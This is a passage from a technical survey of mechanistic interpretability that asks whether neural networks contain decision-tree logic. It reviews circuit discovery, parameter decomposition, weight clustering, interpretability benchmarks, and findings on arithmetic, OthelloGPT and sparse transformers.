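The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose the tool runs A on (1, 0, 1) and replaces the x1 that enters the second neuron with the 0 from (0, 0, 1). The neuron's value and the output both rise from 0 to 1. But the neuron's sum was exactly zero before the swap, and standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, so the estimated effect is zero. The tool would delete the connection that keeps this branch off. The estimate is right if the tool runs A on (0, 0, 1) and swaps in the 1 from (1, 0, 1). Hanna and colleagues (2024) reduce this kind of error by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs, which gives the correct value in both directions here.

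### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

Most of these tools are designed to find a small circuit, but a circuit can be minimal in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a network that XORs six intermediate results: x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and a constant 0. Their XOR always equals x2.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
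|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | results 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | results 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | results 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | result 1 |

Network B, which outputs x3 + ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - ReLU(x1 + x3 - 1), shows why the difference matters for trees. On the four inputs with x1 = 1, removing any one of its three units causes an error, so a tool that removes one unit at a time returns all three. But the x3 unit and ReLU(x1 + x3 - 1) cancel on these inputs, so removing both together leaves the subset-minimal circuit, ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1). Grouping the same two units made B look as modular as A.

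Hadad and colleagues also define a stricter requirement that separates the two networks. The circuit must keep its output when the parts outside it take any values they can reach over a given range of inputs. When x1 = 1, B's x3 unit and its canceller are always equal, so taking both values from the same other input changes nothing. If the values may come from different inputs, they no longer cancel, and only the three-unit circuit passes. In A, the second neuron is zero whenever x1 = 1, so the one-neuron circuit passes even with mixed values. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the allowed values include all such mixtures, adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Removing parts one at a time then leads to a subset-minimal circuit.

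Checking such a requirement on a sample of inputs leaves other inputs untested. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. They use a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other throughout a continuous region of inputs. The table compares this method with sampling on four image tasks. The circuits' parts are neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the other three tasks. Robustness is the share of circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region.

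| Task | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Robust, sampled | Robust, proved | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

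The sampled circuits took less than a second each to find, but most failed on inputs close to the ones used to find them. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. But the guarantee covers only small regions around chosen images, and current verifiers cannot handle large language models. The guarantee also covers only a circuit's outputs, so the problem of different circuits producing the same outputs remains.

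### A hard query and an easy one

Some questions about circuits are hard for any tool to answer, such as whether a circuit agrees with the network on every input. Suppose the network is an exact translation of a Boolean formula, like the compiled networks of Ghoukasian and Kratsios. A circuit with no parts, which always outputs 0, agrees with this network on every input exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. So checking even this trivial circuit means solving the satisfiability problem, which no known method can do quickly for every formula.

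In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved similar results for many circuit queries. One hard query asks for the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on a single input. Checking one candidate circuit takes one run, but the number of candidates doubles with each part added to the network. They also showed that accepting an approximate answer does not generally make such queries easy.

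A quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, is easy to find with binary search, provided that the full network passes the test and the empty circuit fails. The parts are listed in any order, and the search first tests the circuit made of the first half of the list. If that circuit passes, the search tries a shorter portion from the start of the list, and if it fails, a longer one. The search ends with two circuits that differ by one part. The larger passes and the smaller fails, so that part is essential to the larger circuit. With 10,000 parts, this takes about 14 tests. But the search guarantees only that this one part is essential, and the others may be unnecessary.

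The hardness results concern the worst case, and real networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest collection that includes a part from every blocking set is therefore a lower bound on the circuit's size. In some of their runs, removing parts one at a time left a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work. Networks that contain trees might be easier still, because a tree with 16 leaves has at most 16 different paths to find, though no proof of this seems to exist.

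### Splitting the weights into components

Circuit discovery works with the neurons and connections of the network as it stands. If a test lies along a direction that mixes several neurons, no set of whole neurons matches it exactly. Parameter decomposition learns the parts instead. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Each component computes one weighted sum of its inputs, with weights given by V, and adds the result along one output direction, given by U. There can be more components than neurons, which allows for superposition.

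*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) aims to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. In its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, every component is as large as the whole network. The user must choose in advance how many components are active, and gradients determine which ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces these components with the simple matrices above and the gradient estimates with random ablation.

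A small auxiliary network predicts the causal importance g of each component on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training then multiplies each component by a mask

m = g + (1 - g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A needed component keeps its full strength, while a removable one gets any strength from 0 to 1. Apart from one auxiliary term, the quantity to minimize is

‖W - Σ UVᵀ‖² + β₁ · D(masked output, original output) + β₂ · Σ gᵖ.

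The first term makes the components add up to the weights. The second penalizes masks that change the network's output, where D measures the difference between two outputs. The third pushes every importance toward zero, so a component stays important only if removing it changes the output. The result is a list of components and the importance of each one for each input.

We can apply the rule to network A by hand. The weights into its two neurons form a matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (-1, 0, 1). If we split the matrix into one component per neuron, each of the four inputs with the answer 1 needs one component and the other four need none, an average of 0.5. If we split it into one component per input variable, the average rises to 0.875. For example, the input (1, 1, 0) needs the components for x1 and x2, and (1, 0, 1) needs the one for x1 to keep the second neuron at zero. The penalty is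 therefore lower with one component per neuron. The two neuron components match the tree's two "yes" leaves, but neither is the root test.

If each unit is one component, all three components of network B are needed on the input (1, 1, 1). The x3 unit and its canceller balance exactly, so removing only one of them changes the output, although removing both does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case and counts both components as important, because the output has to be preserved under every combination of removals. The method can therefore distinguish a branch that is off from two parts that cancel.

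### Results on toy models and language models

The clearest toy result is from a network that represents five features in two dimensions. Stochastic parameter decomposition had 20 components available and used five, one for each feature. Their directions matched the true ones with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths were off by less than 1% on average. The earlier attribution-based version made the components about 10% too short. The stochastic version also matched all the true directions in a network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

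Another toy model, the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs from the dispute about compressed computation, is a weaker test because Bushnaq and colleagues were not sure beforehand whether its output weights should be split. The attribution-based method split them into 100 components, while the stochastic method treated them as a single block, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider more accurate. Both methods split the input weights into one component per input. However, Bhagat and colleagues found that the network gains its advantage by fitting a mixing term, so these 100 components need not correspond to 100 separately computed functions.

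The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging removals instead of relying only on random ones. It also penalizes components that are needed on many inputs, which discourages a problem that can sometimes occur, where two unrelated mechanisms merge into one component. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a component took part in one computation when its weighted sum was strongly positive and in another when it was strongly negative. In a tree, such a merger could join the two sides of an oblique split. The penalty for a component needed on n inputs is roughly n · log₂(1 + n), which is 666 for 100 inputs. Two components needed on 50 inputs each have a total penalty of only 567, so training favors keeping the mechanisms separate.

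Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four blocks and 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 matrices into 9,972 components that are ever used, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Running the model with only the needed components raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against a 20-step search for harmful removals, but a 160-step search made the output useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but a collapse this large means that some "unneeded" components matter in combination.

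Later methods reach larger models by decomposing less of them.

| Method | Largest model | What the method splits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition (2026) | four blocks, 67 million parameters | all matrices except those that encode and decode tokens |
| Targeted decomposition (2026) | 12 blocks, 85 million parameters without token encodings | only the parts used on chosen inputs |
| Activation-supported decomposition (2026) | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion parameters | one matrix |

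*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces targeted decomposition, which gives each of the model's weight matrices a leftover matrix for everything that the chosen inputs don't use. In the four-block model, the method found 1,638 components used for CSS, a language for the layout of web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The paper also reports that full decompositions depend on their random starting values. Two runs on the same model should find nearly the same parts, but their best-matching directions had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 and 0.51.

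Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tied each component to a feature in the activations and trained it to reproduce the output of its own matrix, not the whole model. To score the components, they showed a language model four inputs that activate one component and one input from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62 and the adversarial method 0.20, the same as guessing. But they dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and hold up when removed separately. Their components are easier to describe but less firmly tied to how the network computes its answer.

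*Local loss landscape decomposition*, another related method, looks for directions in the weights by reconstructing the gradients for individual inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) contrasts this with the other methods, which reconstruct the weights themselves.

### Few components per input and the branches of a tree

A decision tree also uses few of its parts at a time. In a balanced tree of depth 4, each input passes through 4 of the 15 splits and reaches 1 of the 16 leaves. If a decomposition finds that each input needs only a few components, the network could be implementing a tree or one of many other sparse procedures. For example, a network that stores 10,000 unrelated facts uses only a few of them at once.

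The combinations of components needed for each input would be more informative. In a tree, the parts for two sibling branches are never needed together, and the parts for a lower split are needed only with those for the splits above it. With one component per split, a full tree of depth 4 has 15 components but produces only eight sets, one for each of its lowest splits, whereas 15 independent features could produce 32,768. An experimenter could count the sets and check whether they fit this pattern.

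Causal importance could reveal a path even in a network that evaluates every split in parallel. In the version of network A with a copying layer, the copy of x3 equals 1 on the input (1, 1, 1). Weakening that copy by any amount leaves the output at 1, so its importance is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues record how strongly each component responds and whether the output depends on it. Components that respond on every branch but matter only on their own branch would indicate a tree that fails the silence test and passes the others.

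None of the toy models or language models in these papers contains a planted decision tree, and there seems to be no published test of parameter decomposition on one. In the nearest result, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the 12-block model on two prompts common in Python code, "import numpy as", which it completes with "np", and "import pandas as", which it completes with "pd". Some of the 248 components mattered only for the first prompt, some only for the second, and the rest for both, much as two paths through a decision tree can have shared and separate parts. Removing the prompt-specific components suppressed both completions and hardly affected other text. Swapping the output directions within two pairs of components made the model answer "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas.

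These experiments resemble the removal and swapping tests, and the swap is strong evidence because training did not optimize for it. But two memorized phrases could be two entries in a lookup table with no shared root test. To look for a shared root test, an experimenter would have to find a shared component that determines which completion follows, and change the completion by altering only that component.

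### Clusters in the weights and learned masks

Older measures of modularity test whether a network's neurons fall into separate groups. One approach links the neurons according to the weights between them, then looks for a way to divide them that cuts little total weight. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) found that trained networks were usually easier to divide than untrained ones, and often easier to divide than networks with the same weights shuffled. Training thus produces some grouping, though the result doesn't show what the groups compute.

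The example networks A and B show how misleading this can be for trees. All their weights have size 1. In both networks, the best division puts x1, x2 and the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) on one side and everything else on the other. This cuts two of six links in A and two of eight in B, so B scores as more modular. The measure counts the x3 unit and its canceller as a tight group, but it doesn't reflect that they are active on a branch that doesn't need them.

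Another approach keeps the weights fixed and trains a mask that selects which of them to keep so that the network still performs one part of its task. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2021) used masks to test whether networks reuse the same weights when one operation appears in different roles. The networks mostly did not, so a tree extracted from one of them could contain the same split several times. Masks share a weakness with small circuits, because a mask trained on B's inputs with x1 = 1 may keep only ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and hide the cancellation.

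Newer work looks for components other than groups of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the components of attention layers typically span several heads, so clustering the heads would miss them. But their method trains the components to be separable, which biases it toward finding modularity. A fair test would compare the number of components needed for the trained network with the number needed for an untrained network of the same size, at the same level of error.

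### Testing the tools on known circuits

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable in the program its own directions, so researchers know the correct circuit exactly. But compiled weights are much simpler than learned ones, because most of them are zero, variables don't share directions, and parts that the program doesn't use do nothing. A tool can therefore succeed on a compiled network and still fail on a trained one.

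InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), narrows this gap by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. Training adjusts the weights until interchange interventions give the results that the program predicts, and it penalizes any influence from parts outside the circuit. The weights come from gradient descent and look more natural, but the circuit is still known. Sun and Toneva used the same group's technique to make the 600 transformers for their equivalence test, all at least 96% accurate.

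Even these networks differ from ordinary ones, because training forces the rule into assigned places. Ordinary training might have spread the rule over shared neurons or found another procedure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues (2025), adds pretrained language models and tests separately whether tools can find circuits and whether they can find variables. Gradient-based methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. But nobody knows the correct circuit for most pretrained models, so a benchmark has to score how well a small circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and a good score doesn't rule out rival circuits.

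### What a tree detector would have to report

A tree detector would take a trained network and return a decision tree, along with where each part of the tree is located in the network. The table compares this output with what existing tools return.

| Output needed | Circuit discovery | Parameter decomposition | Weight clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits: what each test compares, and where its result is stored | location only | a direction, but no threshold | no |
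| Order: which split determines whether another matters | no | indirectly, from the components needed together | no |
| Leaves: the answer and the inputs that reach it | one circuit per leaf, if run on each input | the set of components for each input | no |
| Confidence | a proof about outputs, in certified versions | agreement between repeated runs | comparison with shuffled weights |

Other methods supply some of the missing pieces. Adler and colleagues could tell from a network's weights which inputs belong together, and Huang and colleagues' method returns a whole program, but neither was designed to return a tree. A detector should also be able to report when two tests on a path have no order and when the network contains no tree. Without that last option, it would return a tree for any ReLU network, as the exact conversion does.

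Scoring a detector requires a benchmark of networks known to implement particular decision trees. None of the test sets above measures how well a tool recovers a tree's splits, their order and its leaves. Some datasets are labelled by known trees, but an ordinary network trained on them may have learned a different procedure, so the labelling tree can't reliably be used to check a detector's output. Biau and colleagues' method compiles trees directly into networks, and InterpBench's training method could produce trained networks that implement the same trees. The benchmark should include some networks that evaluate all their splits in parallel and others that skip the branches they don't need.

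The benchmark would also need networks that produce the same outputs as a tree without containing the tree, such as larger variants of network B. For each network with a planted tree, it could record how many splits the detector found, how many parent-child pairs it got right, and how many inputs it assigned to the correct leaf. For the networks without trees, it would count false detections. It could also score the detector's confidence by checking, for example, whether about nine in ten of the splits reported with 90% confidence are real.

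## Decision logic in language models

Nobody builds the decision logic into an ordinary language model by hand, so researchers have no list of correct splits to check their findings against. They also have to distinguish rules that only describe a model's behaviour from rules that are part of its mechanism. For example, any model that writes valid Python closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. This rule predicts the model's output, but it is part of the mechanism only if the model internally represents the type of the opening mark and changing that representation changes the closing mark.

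### Many small rules for one sum

A language model can complete "226 - 68 =" with 158 without writing down any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, do such arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

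Most of the detail comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. From layer 16 on, the MLPs at that position produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to answer most arithmetic problems correctly. These neurons respond to a few kinds of pattern.

| Kind of rule | When the neuron is most active |
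|---|---|
| Range | one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | one of the numbers or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even |
| Digit pattern | the digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of two to four particular numbers |

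Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. Others respond to a property of one number and pass that information to later layers.

Suppose three neurons are active when a language model computes 226 - 68. One raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, another raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, and the third puts 158 ahead. The neurons' rules work like votes. They have no order, and unlike in a decision tree, the result of one rule doesn't determine whether another applies.

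To match neurons to rules, Nikankin and colleagues compared all the arithmetic problems a rule covers with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they assigned the neuron to the rule. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator this way.

The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. About half of all sums start with an even number, so a random list would overlap with that rule by about 50%, but with a rule that covers 3% of sums by only 3%. The method also compares each neuron with many rules, including remainders for 11 different divisors, which makes chance matches more likely. The 91% is therefore an upper estimate of how many neurons follow a simple rule.

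Two ablation experiments tested whether the rules matter. In one, the researchers set all the neurons for a rule to zero. Accuracy on the sums that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. The drop was limited partly because other rules supported the same answers, and partly because some neurons did not respond to every sum their rule covers. In the other, the researchers chose the neurons separately for each sum, based on the rules that should apply to it. Removing these neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

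The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than sums it got right, but their combined effect in favor of the correct answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from its training, the rules were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well, and did not replace an earlier method.

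### Later work on arithmetic

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that particular neurons matter for arithmetic, but they also find that these neurons are more organized than the word "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues sorted neurons by the digit of the result they help produce, and ran interchange interventions on one group at a time. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source, swapping in the source's units group changed the answer to 573, which has the source's last digit and the base's other two.

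The table gives the share of swaps that changed the intended digit and left the other two alone.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
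| | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

In the largest model most of the swaps failed, and these results are for the best of seven cutoffs for group membership. The groups are also large, together covering about 60% of the neurons in a typical MLP layer of the smaller Llama model. The main experiments leave out sums with carries, where the digits depend on each other, although Baeumel and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that the same mechanisms handle carries.

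The two accounts are compatible, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 fits a digit pattern and could also belong to the units group. Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues also found digit groups in Gemma 2, which reads numbers this way. They cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which one pathway estimates the size of a sum and another computes its last digit.

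The rules also seem not to depend on how a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and belonged to the same kinds of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one usually corrected the answer, and did so in more than 97% of cases for addition and subtraction.

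This result shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it. The successful run had the same two numbers and had already reached the right answer, so copying its late activations could transfer that answer regardless of how it was computed. The evidence that the neurons follow the same rules still depends on the 60% overlap.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a field divided between algorithmic and heuristic explanations of how language models add. On the algorithmic side, it cites Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who propose that mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock method from modular addition. A wave that repeats every ten numbers would make some neurons respond to particular last digits, so the two explanations may partly describe the same neurons. An experimenter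 could distinguish the explanations by shifting a number's position on the helix and checking whether all the neurons that respond to digits and remainders change accordingly.

### Rules on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Any one of several lines can make a square legal, so legality is an OR of ANDs, where each AND describes one line, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine".

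OthelloGPT is a 25-million-parameter transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board, but more than 99% of its predictions are legal. Earlier researchers found that linear probes can read the board from its activations, and that changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the moves it predicts. A 2024 analysis also found neurons that follow explicit rules. For example, one neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "opponent's" when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

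*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for neurons that follow rules. For each MLP neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree of depth 4 that predicts the neuron's activation from the state of the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. They then rewrote the tree's paths to high activation as an OR of ANDs. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees did better than linear models and an older rule-learning program.

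Each tree approximates a single neuron, and its input is the true board state rather than the model's internal representation of it. Even so, the model predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees' predictions. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values.

A finer experiment tested single rules. For each square, the researchers chose two lines that could make it legal and set the neurons for one of them to zero. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area, the table shows how often this cut the square's probability to a small fraction of its original value.

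| Probability falls below | When the removed line makes the move legal | When the other line does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own line, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability after the removal, so other parts of the model must support the same rule. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their account is missing some of the model's mechanisms. A tree of depth 4 cannot express a line that takes five conditions, which may account for some of the neurons they could not explain.

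The Othello rules are closer to a DNF than the arithmetic rules are, because a single line is enough to make a move legal, while a single arithmetic rule usually leaves many possible answers. Researchers have not shown in either case that one rule decides whether the model evaluates another.

### A graph for each prompt

Neurons that serve several purposes are hard to describe with rules. To avoid this problem, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a replacement model based on a cross-layer transcoder, which they trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the idea with a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature responds to his name and another to sport, and a feature for basketball activates when both are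 active, which makes this step an AND.

An attribution graph traces such steps for one prompt. Researchers run the original model and record where each attention head attends. They run the replacement model with these attention patterns held fixed and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the tokens. Each contribution, the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, becomes an arrow in the graph. Removing the weak arrows leaves a graph that a person can read.

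Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find a conditional step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks about a person, features for declining to answer are active by default. If the name is familiar, features for familiarity suppress them and the model answers. When the researchers activated the familiarity features for an unknown name, the model made up an answer. This intervention shows that something like a split on "is this name familiar?" affects whether the model answers.

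A graph for one prompt shows only part of such a split, because it normally includes only active features. The graph for a famous name leaves out the features for declining, which are switched off. Inactive neurons are also missing from the graphs of Network A from the first section, which outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) + ReLU(x3 - x1). On the input (1, 1, 0), the graph has arrows from x1 and x2 to the first neuron and from there to the output. The second neuron is inactive, so the graph doesn't show that the network would use x3 if x1 were 0. On (1, 0, 1), both neurons are inactive and the graph is empty, even though x1 keeps the second neuron off.

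Covering a tree with 16 leaves would take at least 16 prompts, and combining their graphs would not recover the tree. The combined graph for A doesn't show that the two neurons are alternatives, and neither does the circuit that a discovery tool finds on all eight inputs. The weights would show it, because the weight from x1 to the second neuron is -1 on every input. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weights between transcoder features in language models are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit. To merge these graphs usefully, researchers would need to group prompts with similar graphs, look for the feature that separates the groups, and check that changing it moves a prompt from one group to another.

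Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides some decisions. If a model applies a rule by choosing which earlier token to attend to, the graph shows what the head copied but not why it attended there. Gao and colleagues write that later work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) made progress on this problem, but that the explanations often involve many heads.

### A layer where the answer settles

Researchers can look for the point at which a model makes a decision even if they don't know the model's rules. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) claim in *The Hard Decision Layer* that transformers commit to an answer to a multiple-choice question at a particular layer. They tested four models on 100 four-option questions from each of four question sets.

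They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, as if the model stopped there. At each layer, they ranked the scores of the letters A to D and noted the rank of the letter the model finally chose. The "hard decision layer" is where the average rank of that letter improves most. If the early layers carry no readable information about the choice, the average rank there is 2.5. If the chosen letter already ranks first in all of them, it is 1.

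The table gives the results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the chosen letter, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54, 1.52 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97, 1.36 |
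| Granite 3.3, 2 billion | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45, 1.73 |

The location was the same for all four sets of questions in Qwen and Mistral, and it differed for only one set in Llama and Granite. Further training on the questions did not change it in Qwen, and neither did using three or five options.

The change is abrupt only in Qwen. In the other models, many answers still change after the decision layer. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest skipping the layers after it to save computation, but in Llama this would reduce accuracy on CommonsenseQA by about 17 percentage points. Any model whose predictions improve with depth also has a decision layer under this definition, because even a gradual improvement is fastest at some layer.

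An abrupt change could also reflect a change of format rather than a test, because the logit lens can read an answer only once it is in a form that the output step can use. A model might compute the content of an answer in earlier layers and convert it to a letter at layer 25. A result with different labels gives this explanation some support. When the options were labelled with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 was only 57%, although its final accuracy was 77%.

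An interchange intervention could test whether the model has already chosen its answer before the decision layer. An experimenter could take two questions with different correct letters and, just before that layer, replace the first question's final-position activations with the second's. If the output switched to the second question's letter, those activations already determined the choice, even though the logit lens could not read it. If the output didn't switch, information that arrives at or after the decision layer must determine the letter. Aravindan and Kejriwal report no interventions on activations. Even a switch would only show where the model reaches an answer, which corresponds to a leaf of a decision tree, and would not identify the splits that lead there.

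### Training models with few connections

All of these methods try to simplify a model after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code with almost all the weights set to zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix. They let every weight be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

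They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. For each task, they learned a mask that removes as many parts as possible while keeping the error below a set level, and fixed the removed parts at their average values.

The circuit that closes strings needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its steps are:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. A second becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
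- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The token at the end of the string has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark.
- The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark and a negative value leads it to write a single one.

This is an explicit split between two outcomes, and the sign of one number gives the result. The parts in the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that a researcher could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

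Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a second head becomes active only if that average is high enough, so the circuit splits on a graded quantity. Because of the averaging, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same value as one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and found that it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

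The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same prediction error on the training data. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's ability, and Gao and colleagues have not kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the model's size while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both.

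A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, investigates whether single weights have their own meaning. It examines the coding model from Gao and colleagues, a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary Pythia model. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the ordinary ones.

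Readable logic may also form in models whose training doesn't reward it. Circuit size depends on the units being counted, and an ordinary model may store the same test along a direction that mixes many neurons. Ordinary models fail on the same long lists, which suggests that they also average over brackets. Gao and colleagues provided more direct evidence by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. In OthelloGPT, nearly half of the neurons in one layer were readable without any such reward, although that model learned from a game with simple rules. Sparse training rewards logic that fits into a few neurons and connections, which makes the logic easier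 to find.

### Comparing the findings with the four tests

The table compares the findings with the criterion for an explicit modular tree.

| Finding | Reading | Swapping | Removal | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rules | partly, by overlap with known patterns | partly, for groups of neurons that produce one digit | partly, with larger losses on matching sums | not tested |
| Othello rules | yes, for nearly half of the neurons in layer 5 | not tested for single rules | partly, with larger losses on the matching line | not tested |
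| Decision layer | only the final answer | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Quotation marks in a sparse model | yes | yes, including through a bridge to an ordinary model | only for the whole circuit | fails, because both outcomes use the same parts |

The quotation-mark circuit does best, but it has only one split. Its failure on silence is harmless because a signal cannot be positive and negative at once. None of the findings shows a model using the result of one test to choose the next.

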